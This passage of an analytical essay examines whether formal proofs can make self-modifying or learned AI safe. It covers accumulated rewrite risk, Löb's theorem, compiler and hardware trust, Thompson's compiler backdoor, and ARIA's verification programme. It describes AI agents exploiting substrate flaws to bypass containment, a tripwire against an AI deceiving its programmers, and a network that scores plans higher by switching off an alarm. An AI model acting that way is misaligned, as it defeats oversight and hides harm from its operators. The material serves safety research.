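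Now suppose that a checker approves a rewrite only if it comes with a proof that the invariant survives. A bad rewrite can still get through if the specification leaves out something people care about, if the axioms are inconsistent, so that false theorems have proofs too, or if the checker accepts invalid proofs. All the proofs share these flaws, so if there is a 5% chance that at least one exists, they contribute at most 5% to the total risk, however many times the AI rewrites itself. That is still a frightening risk, and Yudkowsky said that his approach was not 100% safe. He claimed that keeping risks from multiplying leaves some chance of success instead of almost none.

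The proof checker deserves more suspicion here than in ordinary verification. Monniaux and Boulmé thought a compiler author was highly unlikely to hit a critical bug in Coq by accident. An AI that searches vast numbers of candidate proofs for any that the checker accepts is much more likely to find such a bug, even if it isn't trying to cheat.

The calculation also assumes that the risk per rewrite stays roughly constant. If the risk starts at 0.1% and halves with each rewrite, the total never reaches 0.2%. An AI might achieve something like this by getting better at checking itself. But its code may also get harder to check as it grows, and an AI whose goals had already changed would use its better checking to protect the new goals. Yudkowsky's conclusion that any independent risk adds up to near-certain failure is therefore mathematically too strong, though a steadily falling risk would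 need an explanation.

### Whether an AI could repair its goals

Accumulated errors matter only if they last. In 2001 Yudkowsky had expected an AI to find and repair most of its errors, but the 2013 discussion shows why he no longer relied on this for goals. He argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong values. If an AI believes that things fall upwards, its predictions fail and the parts of the system that still work can detect the error. If a cosmic ray flips a bit and makes the AI revise all its beliefs in the wrong direction, he expected it to collapse "in a pile of parts". But if a fault changes 10% of the AI's goals, no prediction fails, so the AI gets no signal that those goals conflict with the other 90%.

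Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, questioned the distinction. He argued that if programmers correctly write the rule by which an AI works out what it should value, and the AI learns the details from evidence, then its goals are conclusions, much like its beliefs. A fault that damaged one would probably damage the other. This seems right for the details, because people's reactions would supply some of the missing feedback. The rule gets no such feedback, and Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would have to code it explicitly.

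Steinhardt also pointed out that no single part of the brain makes a decision, and that a brain can keep working after losing a part. He wanted this kind of robustness in an AI and doubted that theorem-proving could provide most of it. Yudkowsky answered that brains are robust mainly against the conditions that shaped them, and that people can't edit their own code. He didn't think testing could give even a 90% chance that a superintelligence would work. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, described the disagreement as a choice between responding to complexity by trying harder to get formal guarantees and responding by moving towards statistical ones.

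Yudkowsky wanted a proof about the AI's reasoning rather than about the outside world, which he thought was a poor fit for formal logic. The AI would reason about the world with probabilities. The theorem might state, for example, that after any rewrite the AI can still be expected to improve the way it revises its beliefs in light of evidence. He argued that logic is better suited to proving things about the reasoning, because the reasoning runs on transistors, which behave as logic describes.

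### What the argument takes for granted

The argument relies on the lower layers when it assumes that transistors behave predictably. In his reply to Fox and Sotala, Yudkowsky said that an AI could avoid an independent risk at each rewrite because it would at first modify itself in "the highly deterministic environment of a computer chip". He and his colleagues had made the same point in 2010. Inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue could show that it searched for winning positions, though not that it would beat Garry Kasparov. They hoped for similarly strong guarantees about what an AI was trying to do, because its code runs on an almost perfectly deterministic chip.

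A deterministic chip can still give wrong results. Intel's 1994 Pentium processor always got 1.33374 instead of 1.33382 when it divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727. Manolios (2006), in *Refinement and Theorem Proving*, puts the cost to Intel at $475 million. In the argument about accumulation, such a bug is at least a shared flaw, like an inconsistent axiom.

Random hardware faults are different because their risk grows with the number of steps checked. In theory, a proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, but a physical machine has to check the steps one at a time, and a fault can occur at any of them. With a billion rewrites and ten billion steps per proof, there are 10¹⁹ steps in all. If a bit flip makes the checker approve a harmful rewrite once in 10²⁰ steps, the total risk is about 10%. Engineers can easily deal with this by checking each proof again on a second machine,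 since both would have to fail on the same proof. They must also protect the approved code while the AI copies it into memory, because the checker can't detect a bit that flips after the check.

Compilers are a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's argument, and he doesn't mention them in his reply. If an AI proves its new source code correct and then compiles it, each rewrite gives the compiler a program it has never compiled before. Compiler bugs often affect only unusual combinations of code, so every new program could trigger one. Suppose each rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-billion chance that the compiler damages the AI's goals. After a billion rewrites the total risk is about 63%, the same as if the AI had skipped the proofs and each rewrite had a one-in-a-billion chance of damaging its goals.

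Running the compiler twice would repeat the mistake. The AI could instead prove each rewrite correct at the level of machine code, so that the proof doesn't depend on the compiler. Or it could use a verified compiler, for which a single proof covers every program it translates. Either way, the risk from the compiler no longer grows with the number of rewrites. So anyone who accepts that risk accumulates across rewrites has a strong reason to verify at least this part of the substrate, stronger than for an AI whose code never changes.

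A commenter who replied to Fox and Sotala worried that a flipped bit could make an AI pursue something worthless, and thought it would be foolish to run even a proven design on ordinary machines. The commenter had seen no analysis of hardware in the discussions of Friendly AI, but still expected reliable hardware to be an easier engineering problem than reliable software. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director at the time, took a similar view in the 2013 discussion, comparing building an AI to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers prove some properties, test some parts and duplicate hardware to guard against cosmic rays.

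Fox and Sotala argued that because errors and compromises will enter any implementation, the running system will never be provably friendly, and even a theoretically perfect design needs the same protections as a messy one. Yudkowsky accepted some of these protections as fallbacks. For instance, a tripwire could shut an AI down as soon as it began looking for ways to deceive its programmers. But an AI that rewrites its own code will keep the tripwire only if it prefers to be shut down and examined in that situation, and he described designing goals with this property as a hard open problem. He also argued that if the tripwire goes off, people should abandon the whole approach rather than fix whatever triggered it and carry on.

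### What MIRI meant by "provably"

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), Goertzel disputed the view that anyone who builds advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He had looked for a rigorous argument for this view and found none. He expected people to learn how to make AI safe by experimenting with early systems. He also objected that proofs describe mathematical computers, whereas real computers are physical objects, and physicists keep revising their theories.

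Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Goertzel had the wrong kind of proof in mind. They took Yudkowsky to want a structural proof, in which the AI proves to itself that a rewrite preserves its values. A new theory of physics would not change how existing chips behave. It could only reveal ways of disturbing a chip that the earlier model had left out.

Cryptographers have already met that problem, as MIRI pointed out in its 2013 essay on mathematical proofs. An encryption system counts as "provably secure" if breaking it would require solving a problem believed to be hard, such as factoring a very large number. Michael Rabin designed such a system in 1979, but Ron Rivest soon noticed that it would be much easier to break if an attacker could trick a user into decrypting chosen messages. Attackers have also extracted information from the power a machine consumes while running a cipher, which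 most security proofs don't model. Researchers published a four-page security proof in 2007, and two years later others showed that it contained an error and that the scheme was easy to break.

MIRI took these cases as a warning against expecting certainty from proof. It also expected friendliness to be harder to specify than security or ordinary safety, because the specification involves a lot of philosophy. But it claimed that a Friendly AI might work if people proved it correct, and definitely would not if they didn't. The examples from cryptography support saying only that a proven AI might work. The claim that an unproven AI would definitely fail needs something like the argument about a billion rewrites, which the essay doesn't give.

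The essay at first reported finding no case of Yudkowsky using the phrase "provably Friendly". A reader then sent in several passages, which MIRI added in a note in October 2014. In one, from October 2008, Yudkowsky wrote of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining the phrase. Goertzel's reading was therefore understandable, even if Yudkowsky's 2005 message is about rewrites.

MIRI suggested that people might prove only the top control layer. If the AI can freely rewrite its other parts, such as its vision system or planning routines, those changes must never be able to alter the proven layer. Someone would have to prove that the layers can't write to each other's memory, and keep that true through every rewrite. Goertzel had hoped to get this kind of separation from Haskell, and enforcing it is one of the main jobs of an operating-system kernel.

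### An AI that cannot trust its own logic

Even with perfect hardware, an AI that proves things about its successors is limited by a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem applies to any formal system T that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and to any statement S. If T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", then T can already prove S. So T can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, only that this holds for statements it can already prove.

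To see why, let S be the false statement 0 = 1. Suppose T could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". This amounts to proving that T is consistent, because a consistent system never proves 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T could then prove 0 = 1, so a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

An AI that acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe might consider building a smarter successor that follows the same rule. It can't predict everything the successor will do, or it would have no need to build it. It would like to reason that the successor will act only on a proof in T, that whatever T proves is true, and that every action will therefore be safe. Löb's theorem blocks the middle step. The AI can approve a successor that uses a weaker system if T can prove that system sound. But this successor can only approve one that uses a weaker system still, so each generation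 loses some reasoning power.

Benja Fallenstein of MIRI and Ramana Kumar worked on this obstacle in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). They built a tool in HOL4, a proof assistant that, like HOL Light, is based on the logic HOL. The tool takes a proof that a statement S is provable in HOL and produces S itself as a theorem. To justify this step, they constructed a model of HOL inside HOL and showed that S has the same meaning inside the model as outside it.

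HOL can't prove that such a model exists, so Fallenstein and Kumar had to assume a *large cardinal*, an infinity too big for the usual axioms of mathematics to prove it exists. This is consistent with Löb's theorem because the extra assumption makes the outer system stronger than the one it proves sound. They used an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions to extend the method into a technique for verifying systems that can replace themselves.

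The large cardinal axioms become part of the trusted base. On Yudkowsky's argument, this is reasonable because people have to accept them only once, however many times the AI rewrites itself. But the result concerns how a system can reason about its own proofs, and it assumes that the machine carries out that reasoning correctly, so the compiler and the chip remain in the trusted base too.

### How engineers check chips

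Yoav Hollander, who spent his career checking chips and created e, a language that chip engineers use to generate tests, objected to Yudkowsky's comparison with chips. *MIRIx Israel Meeting Summary* (2015) reports a talk he gave in Tel Aviv that October, in which he said that formal verification has strong limits at every level, from the smallest arithmetic component on a chip to a whole system such as an airport. He said that even floating-point division, the operation that was faulty in the Pentium, could barely be formally verified.

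Chip makers simulate most of a design on enormous numbers of test inputs, and use proof for selected parts where it works well or where a mistake would be especially expensive. Yudkowsky's phrase about engineers who "prove a chip valid" therefore applies only to some parts of a chip. In the 2013 discussion he made a more modest claim, that engineers were relying more on proof and less on statistical testing over time. That can be true even though they still check most of a design by testing.

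Hollander's point weakens the argument for proof in two ways. If people with large budgets and strong incentives can't prove an entire commercial processor correct, it is less plausible that an AI's designers will prove something comparable about a mind. And if tests are the main evidence that a chip works, an AI's proofs about its own rewrites rest on tests too. The second problem is milder than it first appears, because the chip stays the same while the software changes. A design fault in the chip is therefore closer to one risk shared by all the rewrites than to a billion separate risks.

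Hollander still urged his fellow verification engineers to take an interest in friendly AI in *Verifying friendly AI* (2015), a post on the blog of his vehicle-testing company, Foretellix. He expected to contribute only indirectly himself, through his work on robots and self-driving vehicles. In a note added in July 2026, he wrote that he was now trying to contribute directly, and pointed readers to his writing on alignment as a verification problem.

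Formal verification can also cover a whole processor. In *FM9001 Release Announcement*, Warren Hunt (1995) published a machine-checked proof for the FM9001, a 32-bit processor that its makers had also built as a physical chip. The proof connects the list of gates and wires with the behaviour that a machine-code programmer relies on. The FM9001 was far simpler than the 155-million-transistor chips that Yudkowsky wrote about, but Hunt and his colleagues also verified several compilers and applications that ran on it.

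## The case for verifying every layer down to the hardware

If proofs like those by Hunt and his colleagues fit together, they form a chain from a program's source code to the circuits that run it. Some writers think a safe AI needs such a chain, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A safety proof is about an abstract program.
2. Only the physical machine that runs the program affects the world.
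3. So the proof tells people what will happen in the world only if each layer of the machine preserves the meaning of the layer above.
4. A layer that nobody has proved correct may fail to do this.
5. A capable AI, or an attacker who uses one, can find rare failures that ordinary use would never trigger.
6. So every layer needs a proof, down to the hardware.

Few people would dispute the first four steps. The argument depends mostly on the claims that rare failures will be found and that proof is the only good defence against them.

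"Preserving the meaning" has an exact definition. A behaviour is a complete record of what goes into a program and what comes out. Write B(X) for the set of behaviours that a layer X can produce. A lower layer L *refines* an upper layer U if B(L) ⊆ B(U), so that L never does anything U would not allow. If S is the set of safe behaviours, the whole chain looks like this:

B(processor) ⊆ B(machine code) ⊆ B(source code) ⊆ S

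Therefore, everything the processor does is safe. Different teams can prove the links separately and in any order. But if one link is missing, the other proofs establish nothing about the processor, however good they are.

### A sum that comes out negative

A commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* worried that an overflow might change how much an AI valued cheesecake. For example, suppose an AI scores each action by adding its effect on patients to its effect on everyone else, then takes the action with the highest total. Its programmers have proved that this rule always picks the best action.

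The program stores each total as a 32-bit signed integer, which can hold values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The machine in effect subtracts 2³² (4,294,967,296) from any total above this range and adds it to any total below.

| Action | Effect on patients | Effect on others | True total | Stored total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure a disease | 2,000,000,000 | 300,000,000 | 2,300,000,000 | −1,994,967,296 |
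| Treat its symptoms | 1,500,000,000 | 200,000,000 | 1,700,000,000 | 1,700,000,000 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release a deadly virus | −2,000,000,000 | −300,000,000 | −2,300,000,000 | 1,994,967,296 |

The overflow ranks the best action last and the worst action first, so the AI releases the virus even though its decision rule is provably correct. If the overflow affected only the best action, the AI would treat the symptoms, which would be disappointing but not disastrous.

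The compiler and the processor may both have worked perfectly here. Like the proof in Bentley's textbook, the programmers' proof was about ideal integers, but the language uses integers that wrap around. Code from a verified compiler would have computed the same wrong sum. To prevent the error, someone has to prove the decision rule correct for the arithmetic the language uses. For instance, they could show that each effect lies between −1 billion and 1 billion, which guarantees that the total fits.

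The reader drew a stronger conclusion from the example. They argued that because robustness has to continue down to the hardware, a complete solution to Friendliness would already be a working AI, so nobody could solve the safety problem first and build the AI afterwards. This goes too far, because a proof about the design is a separate link in the chain and can be finished before the hardware exists. The reader was right, though, that such a proof doesn't make any machine safe by itself.

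### What a theorem at each layer covers

At the top of the stack, the usual theorem about a programming language is *type safety*. Researchers show that a program that has passed the language's type checks either has finished or can take another step, and that it still passes the checks after each step. So it never reaches a meaningless operation, such as multiplying a number by a sentence. Type safety doesn't rule out the negative total, because −1,994,967,296 is a valid integer. The theorem assumes that the compiler and runtime follow the language's rules. Many programs also call routines written in a less strict language, which the theorem doesn't cover.

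A compiler theorem like CompCert's establishes that any code the compiler produces does only what the source program allows. It applies only to source programs with a defined meaning. If a C program writes past the end of an array, the C standard permits any result, so the theorem guarantees nothing. CompCert's main proof also stops at assembly language. It assumes that the assembler and linker work and that the processor's instructions do what the formal model predicts.

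The runtime of many languages includes a *garbage collector*, which reclaims memory that the program can no longer reach and may move the remaining data to close the gaps. Verifying the collector means proving that everything the program can still reach keeps the same contents and connections, although its addresses may change. The proof assumes that the compiler supplies an accurate list of the places where the program keeps addresses. If the list omits the place that holds the only address of a table of pressure limits, the collector treats the table as unreachable, and other data may overwrite it. The proof also assumes that no other program writes to this memory.

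The operating-system kernel's job is to prevent such interference. The seL4 developers proved that their kernel's code does only what its specification allows, and then that a program cannot change memory it has no permission to change. The kernel enforces this partly by supplying the processor with tables of the addresses each program may use. The proof therefore depends on the processor checking every access against these tables.

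A processor theorem, like Hunt's, shows that a circuit design correctly carries out the instructions that programmers use. It assumes that real gates behave like ideal ones, that signals arrive before the next tick of the clock, and that the factory built the chip as designed. Before anyone can prove such a theorem, someone has to define the instructions precisely. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), explains that processor makers typically describe instructions only in prose manuals hundreds of pages long. Ambiguities in these manuals come to light when two chips behave differently.

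Two correct proofs can also rest on incompatible assumptions. Suppose one processor core stores a new pressure limit and then sets a flag to show that the limit is ready. On an ARM processor, a second core may read the new flag but the old limit, unless the programmer has added instructions that force the right order. If the proof of the checking layer assumes that writes always appear in the order the program makes them, it relies on an incorrect model of the processor. ARIA considers the modelling of this kind of memory unfinished research.

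Refinement also does not guarantee secrecy. Suppose a specification allows a program to print any digit. An implementation that always prints the last digit of your password satisfies it. Ruling this out requires a proof that changing the password never changes the output. Even then, a processor that computes every answer correctly can leak secrets through how long it takes. ARIA gives such leaks as one reason for extending proofs below the source code.

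### What a trained model needs as well

A large neural network needs all of these layers and several more. A *tensor compiler* turns the network's operations on big arrays of numbers into code for a graphics processor, or GPU. Much of the computation happens in *GPU kernels*, which are small programs that thousands of threads run at once. They are unrelated to the kernel of an operating system or a proof assistant. A *driver* passes the work from the operating system to the GPU.

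No published theorem comparable to CompCert's covers the tensor compilers, GPU kernels and drivers that run today's large models. Researchers have proved individual optimizations correct for small experimental tensor languages, but these proofs cover far less than a complete production system.

It isn't even obvious what theorem to prove. GPUs round their results, so the order of operations matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million changes nothing. This means (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, whereas (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Tensor compilers often reorder additions to save time, which violates the exact definition of refinement even when the compilers work as intended.

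A realistic theorem would therefore have to allow some error. It might state that the GPU computes the function defined by the weights to within 0.001. If the scores of a language model's two most likely next words are so close that this error could reverse their order, the theorem permits either word, and the rest of the answer may depend on that word.

Some useful properties don't depend on exact arithmetic. ARIA wants proofs that outsiders can't steal or alter a model's weights, and that customers who share a machine can't see each other's data. These properties are closer to what the seL4 developers have already proved, so they look like a better place to start than the arithmetic.

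### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, who helped create the operating system Unix, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why reading and verifying all the source code is not enough to justify trusting the lower layers.

Thompson changed the source code of a C compiler so that it added a secret password of his own whenever it translated the program that checks users' passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so he made a second change, which caused the compiler to insert both changes into any compiler it translated. He compiled this version once, installed the machine code, and put the original source back.

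Now all the source code is clean. But a suspicious user who recompiles the compiler from it has to use the installed compiler, which puts both changes back. The secret password keeps working in every new version, though it appears in no source file.

A proof about source code can't detect this. The source code of both the password program and the compiler may be provably correct, but the compiler that runs is not a translation of its own source. Thompson pointed out that someone could hide the same trick in an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode (the built-in instructions that control some chips), and that it would be harder to find in lower layers.

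One of several defences, by the computer scientist David Wheeler, uses a second, unrelated compiler. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the installed compiler has not been tampered with and always produces the same output from the same input, the final machine code should match the installed compiler bit for bit. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways to pass this test.

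The developers of CakeML, a verified compiler for a language in the ML family, went further. They included Kumar, who worked with Fallenstein on proofs about HOL. They ran the compiler on its own source inside the proof assistant HOL4. This produced machine code and a theorem that the code correctly implements the compiler, without using an ordinary compiler to translate CakeML's source. But an ordinary compiler did produce the HOL4 program, and a corrupted compiler could in principle make HOL4 accept a false theorem. Checking the proof with independently built software makes a false theorem much less likely to go unnoticed.

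### Why rare faults matter to an optimizer

Ordinary users find bugs by accident. If one input in a trillion triggers a fault, a system that receives a thousand random inputs a second will run for about 32 years on average before the fault occurs. Someone who reads the code and works out the right input can trigger it immediately.

An AI can run into such faults without trying to attack anything. Suppose one plan in a billion causes an overflow that hugely inflates its score. A system that chooses a plan at random has a one-in-a-billion chance of picking a faulty one. If it scores ten billion independent plans and takes the highest, the chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10¹⁰), or about 99.995%, and a faulty plan then wins because of its inflated score. A more powerful search makes this more likely.

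Here, an independent check could take less work than a proof. The AI could send the winning plan to another machine that recalculates its score in a different way. The check covers only one plan, so it can be slow and careful, and an error would have to inflate both scores to go undetected. This works well for accidental faults, but it is a weaker defence against an AI or attacker looking for plans that both machines would score too highly.

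AI can find old and obscure faults. ARIA cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 vulnerabilities in the web browser Firefox in two weeks, and Firefox's developer, Mozilla, rated 14 of them high-severity. In October 2026, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models uncovered critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

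These flaws were in an operating system, a browser and a language, and years of ordinary use had not exposed the one in OpenBSD. This is good evidence that a long record of reliable use is a poor guide to whether software will withstand a capable search for flaws. It is weaker evidence that an AI would use such flaws to defeat its own safety design, because that depends on the AI's behaviour as well as its ability.

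In *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), David Dalrymple, a software engineer who founded ARIA's work in this area, gave a similar reason for distrusting tests. He wrote that AI systems can exploit situations beyond human experience or comprehension, and pointed to Go programs that play far better than any human but still have surprising weaknesses. Standard matches had not revealed these weaknesses, which other researchers found by training opponents to look for them.

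### Hardware that runs only proved code

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that malicious AIs will very likely find and exploit weaknesses in any system that hasn't been proven safe. They call mathematical proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, because even a superintelligence can't prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible.

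Their plan uses *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula developed in the 1990s. The owner of a machine publishes a rule, such as that programs may write only to a certain block of memory. A supplier sends a program with a proof that it obeys the rule. Before running the program, the machine checks that the proof is valid and applies to this program and this rule. If someone tampers with the program, either the proof fails the check or the altered program still obeys the rule.

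The owner doesn't have to trust the supplier, so the supplier can be an AI that nobody understands. The owner has to trust the proof checker instead, which can be short. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics.

They would extend the idea to physical devices with *provably compliant hardware*, which would check for a proof before doing anything dangerous. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it with drones. GPUs would not run uncertified AI programs, DNA synthesizers would not work without a proof of safety, and drones would not take off without one. Higher-level rules would control how people could change lower-level ones, perhaps by a formally defined vote.

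Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most powerful programs in the world they describe will not be neural networks, and they acknowledge that this is controversial. AI would discover useful algorithms, and people or other AIs would rewrite them as ordinary code that is easier to verify. That would avoid having to prove things about tensor compilers and rounding. But nobody has rewritten a large language model as readable code that works as well, so the plan depends on a major advance that may not happen.

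They compare the guarantees of compliant hardware to immutable laws of physics. This overstates what proof can do, because a theorem about a chip's design doesn't guarantee the behavior of a chip with a manufacturing defect. One of their examples also shows how a system can satisfy a proof and still be insecure. They report that the code meant to prevent an unauthorized launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. A proof that nobody could launch without the code would have been true, but it would have offered almost no protection because the code was so easy to guess.

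Tegmark and Omohundro's plan requires a verified proof checker and a verified substrate, meaning the operating system and hardware that enforce the rules, but the AI that writes the programs and proofs can remain unverified. They don't want people to verify the substrate before using AI, because they think AI will have to do most of the work. In their view, humans are too slow to build such systems at scale, as the enormous effort behind seL4 showed. They would apply the plan first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to GPUs and the factories that make them.

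The first proofs about the new hardware would therefore have to be checked on today's unverified machines. This resembles the problem Thompson described, but it seems manageable. A checker of a few hundred lines is small enough for several teams to write their own versions independently and run them on different processors. The rest of the plan can then rely on any proof that all the checkers accept.

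### Guarantees of different strengths

Tegmark and Omohundro also contributed to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), in which Dalrymple and colleagues described a broader family of approaches, each with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces evidence that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

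Each part can be weaker or stronger. The world model might be missing, a learned simulator that nobody can inspect, or an explicit theory that experts can examine line by line. The verifier's evidence can range from ordinary tests, which guarantee nothing, through statistical estimates to a proof that the probability of harm is below a stated limit. People can ask for stronger guarantees where more is at stake.

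For the chemical plant, the world model would predict the pressure in each tank from the valve positions. The specification might be that the chance of a tank bursting within a year is at most one in a million. The verifier would check a control program written by an AI and approve it only if it met this limit.

The compiler and the chip limit how strong a guarantee can be, even though they are not among the three parts. Suppose the verifier proves that the risk is at most ε, provided the program runs as written. If δ is the probability that the substrate breaks this assumption, the total risk is at most ε + δ. With ε at one in a million and δ at one in a thousand, the bound is about 0.1%. Lowering ε to one in a billion would hardly change it. So anyone who wants a very strong guarantee needs equally strong evidence about the substrate, while someone who will accept a 1% risk may not need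 to verify the substrate at all. Errors in the world model add to the bound in the same way, and critics of the framework expect them to add much more.

The framework therefore calls for a verifier around an AI that may itself be unverified, and it doesn't specify how good the substrate must be. One practical advantage is that the AI can run on GPUs with unverified drivers while the verifier runs on a separate, simpler computer. Only the verifier's computer and whatever carries out the approved program have to be trustworthy, as long as the AI can't reach them in any other way.

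### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began as an attempt to build such a system. Dalrymple thought it might be impossible to formally verify a fully general AI. He proposed using the AI to write precise specifications for difficult tasks, and then solutions that a checker could certify. The programme's first plan, from early 2024, was to show that this could work in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials. ARIA hoped to persuade people that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifiable *gatekeeper*.

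Dalrymple cancelled the programme's competition for a team to develop specialized AI. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that, because of AI progress, he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills by themselves. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work into tools for modelling and proof, and widened their scope to include the verification of software and hardware.

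Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she concludes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so she wants to make society more resilient instead, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that rapid progress has disproved the original plan's assumption that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from an AI that has to go through it, whereas verified software can also protect them from AIs that other people run without a gatekeeper.

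The programme still relies on untrusted AI and a small, trusted checker. Ammann gives the example of a neural network that controls a power grid. Proving directly that the grid is stable may be infeasible, but another network can learn a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns a number to each state of the grid, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number falls at every step until the grid is stable, the grid must settle. The checker only has to confirm that the number falls this way, so it doesn't matter how the function was found.

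The cybersecurity call emphasizes the substrate more than the gatekeeper plan did. ARIA wants proofs to extend from source code to compiled programs, then to the processor's instructions and eventually to the circuits, because an attacker can still operate in any layer below the last verified one. The call's possible targets for verification include operating systems, compilers and proof checkers. ARIA expects AI to search relentlessly for flaws that would let these checkers accept false proofs.

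ARIA argues that verification could reverse the usual advantage of attackers, who need to find only one way in while defenders have to block them all. If a proof covers everything a program can do, it leaves no way in for an attacker to find. ARIA applies this argument only to attacks that exploit the behaviour of code. It excludes deception of staff, badly configured systems, physical leaks and tampering with suppliers, the last of which would include Thompson's attack. ARIA estimates that the attacks it does cover account for 30% to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

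Even for these attacks, ARIA doesn't rely on proof alone. Its teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one week for an independent team to try to break it, and one week to review the results. The independent team looks for mistakes in the specification and in the trusted base.

In August 2026, ARIA moved Mathematics for Safe AI, the research area that contained the programme, into a wider one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. The change was mainly administrative. According to a note on the page for Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, the original remit continues in full and the move affected no active funding. By October, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

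ARIA doesn't require a verified substrate before other work can begin. Each team chooses a component where a proof would prevent a lot of harm, and states what it still assumes without proof. The projects on containing AI agents come closest to the original gatekeeper, because they put a verified boundary around an unverified AI. The lower layers matter most for these projects, since an agent that finds a flaw in the operating system or processor beneath the boundary may be able to bypass that boundary.

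## The case that the specification and the learned model matter more

A verified boundary can keep an AI agent away from parts of the machine it has no permission to use, but the agent can still do harm with the permissions it has. Some people think the lower layers are the wrong place to start, since an unsafe AI would still be unsafe on a perfect substrate.

Two separate arguments support this view. The first is that nobody can yet write "friendly" as a formal statement, so there is no statement to prove. This would be a problem even for an AI whose programmers had written and understood every line. The second is that a learned model's behaviour comes from its trained weights. Verifying the code that multiplies those weights would reveal nothing about the weights themselves, even with a perfect formal definition of friendliness.

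### Nobody can write down "friendly"

When a sorting program returned an empty list, people could see what its specification had left out, because everyone agrees on what a sorted list is. Friendliness is much harder to define. To prove that an AI running a chemical plant won't harm anyone, someone has to define harm in terms a proof checker can use. They have to decide, for example, whether it includes a cancer that appears after 30 years, or the loss of a worker's job because the plant runs itself.

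In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell sketches the kind of theorem he would eventually like to prove. Under this theorem, a machine with certain components, connected in a certain way and each with its own learning algorithm, would with very high probability behave almost as well for humans as any machine with the same capabilities could. Nobody knows how to specify "well for humans", though engineers could specify the components today.

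Quinn Dougherty, who enjoyed working with proof assistants and wanted to know whether they offered a useful career in AI safety, examined Russell's sketch in 2021. Dougherty thought people might find a definition of safety that a computer can work with, find one that stays in the language of mathematics or philosophy, or never find one. Verification tools require the first kind of definition. Dougherty estimated a probability of between two thirds and three quarters that an expert in such tools could not make a difference to existential safety.

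Besides the missing definition, Dougherty was less worried about a single fatal slip than about disasters that build up from the average behaviour of many AI systems, which fewer coding errors might not prevent. Dougherty also cited Tony Hoare, a pioneer of proofs about programs, who admitted in 1995 that the world "does not suffer significantly from the kind of problem" his field had set out to solve. Hoare had found that failures in large programs nearly always came from poor analysis of requirements or poor management.

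Hoare's remark is consistent with Rushby's ranking of hazards, but it is about software that nobody was attacking with AI, and Dougherty wondered whether Hoare would say the same about the software of 2020 or 2030. Dougherty's estimate is also about careers, not the probability that an AI can do without verified software, and Dougherty thought proofs about particular components might be critically important.

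Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests programs on random inputs. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he distinguishes four levels: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. At the plant, people might want a tank never to burst, and the specification might require that the controller never request a pressure above 100. A proof can show that the implementation meets this specification, but a corroded tank may still burst at 80.

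Hatfield-Dodds thinks that adding a formal world model only moves the difficulty, because someone then has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather spend the time asking what could go wrong. For the plant, formal modeling and asking that question don't seem to be alternatives, since engineers need to think about corrosion before they can pick the limit. But he is right that the proof doesn't help with this step.

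### A verified program running a badly trained network

Suppose engineers have verified the *inference program*, which runs a trained network, and everything beneath it. Let F(W, x) be the correct output of a network with weights W on an input x. Ignoring rounding, the engineers have proved that the machine outputs F(W, x) for every W and every x.

The network runs the chemical plant. The plant's owners want as much product as possible without leaks, and would score a leak at −1,000 points. During training, the network earned one point per tonne and lost 50 points whenever an alarm sounded. It has learned to predict this training score accurately, and it picks the plan with the highest predicted score.

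| Plan | Tonnes | Alarms | Leaks | Network's score | Value to the owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure 90, alarm on | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Pressure 120, alarm on | 120 | 1 | 1 | 70 | −880 |
| Pressure 120, alarm off | 120 | 0 | 1 | 120 | −880 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

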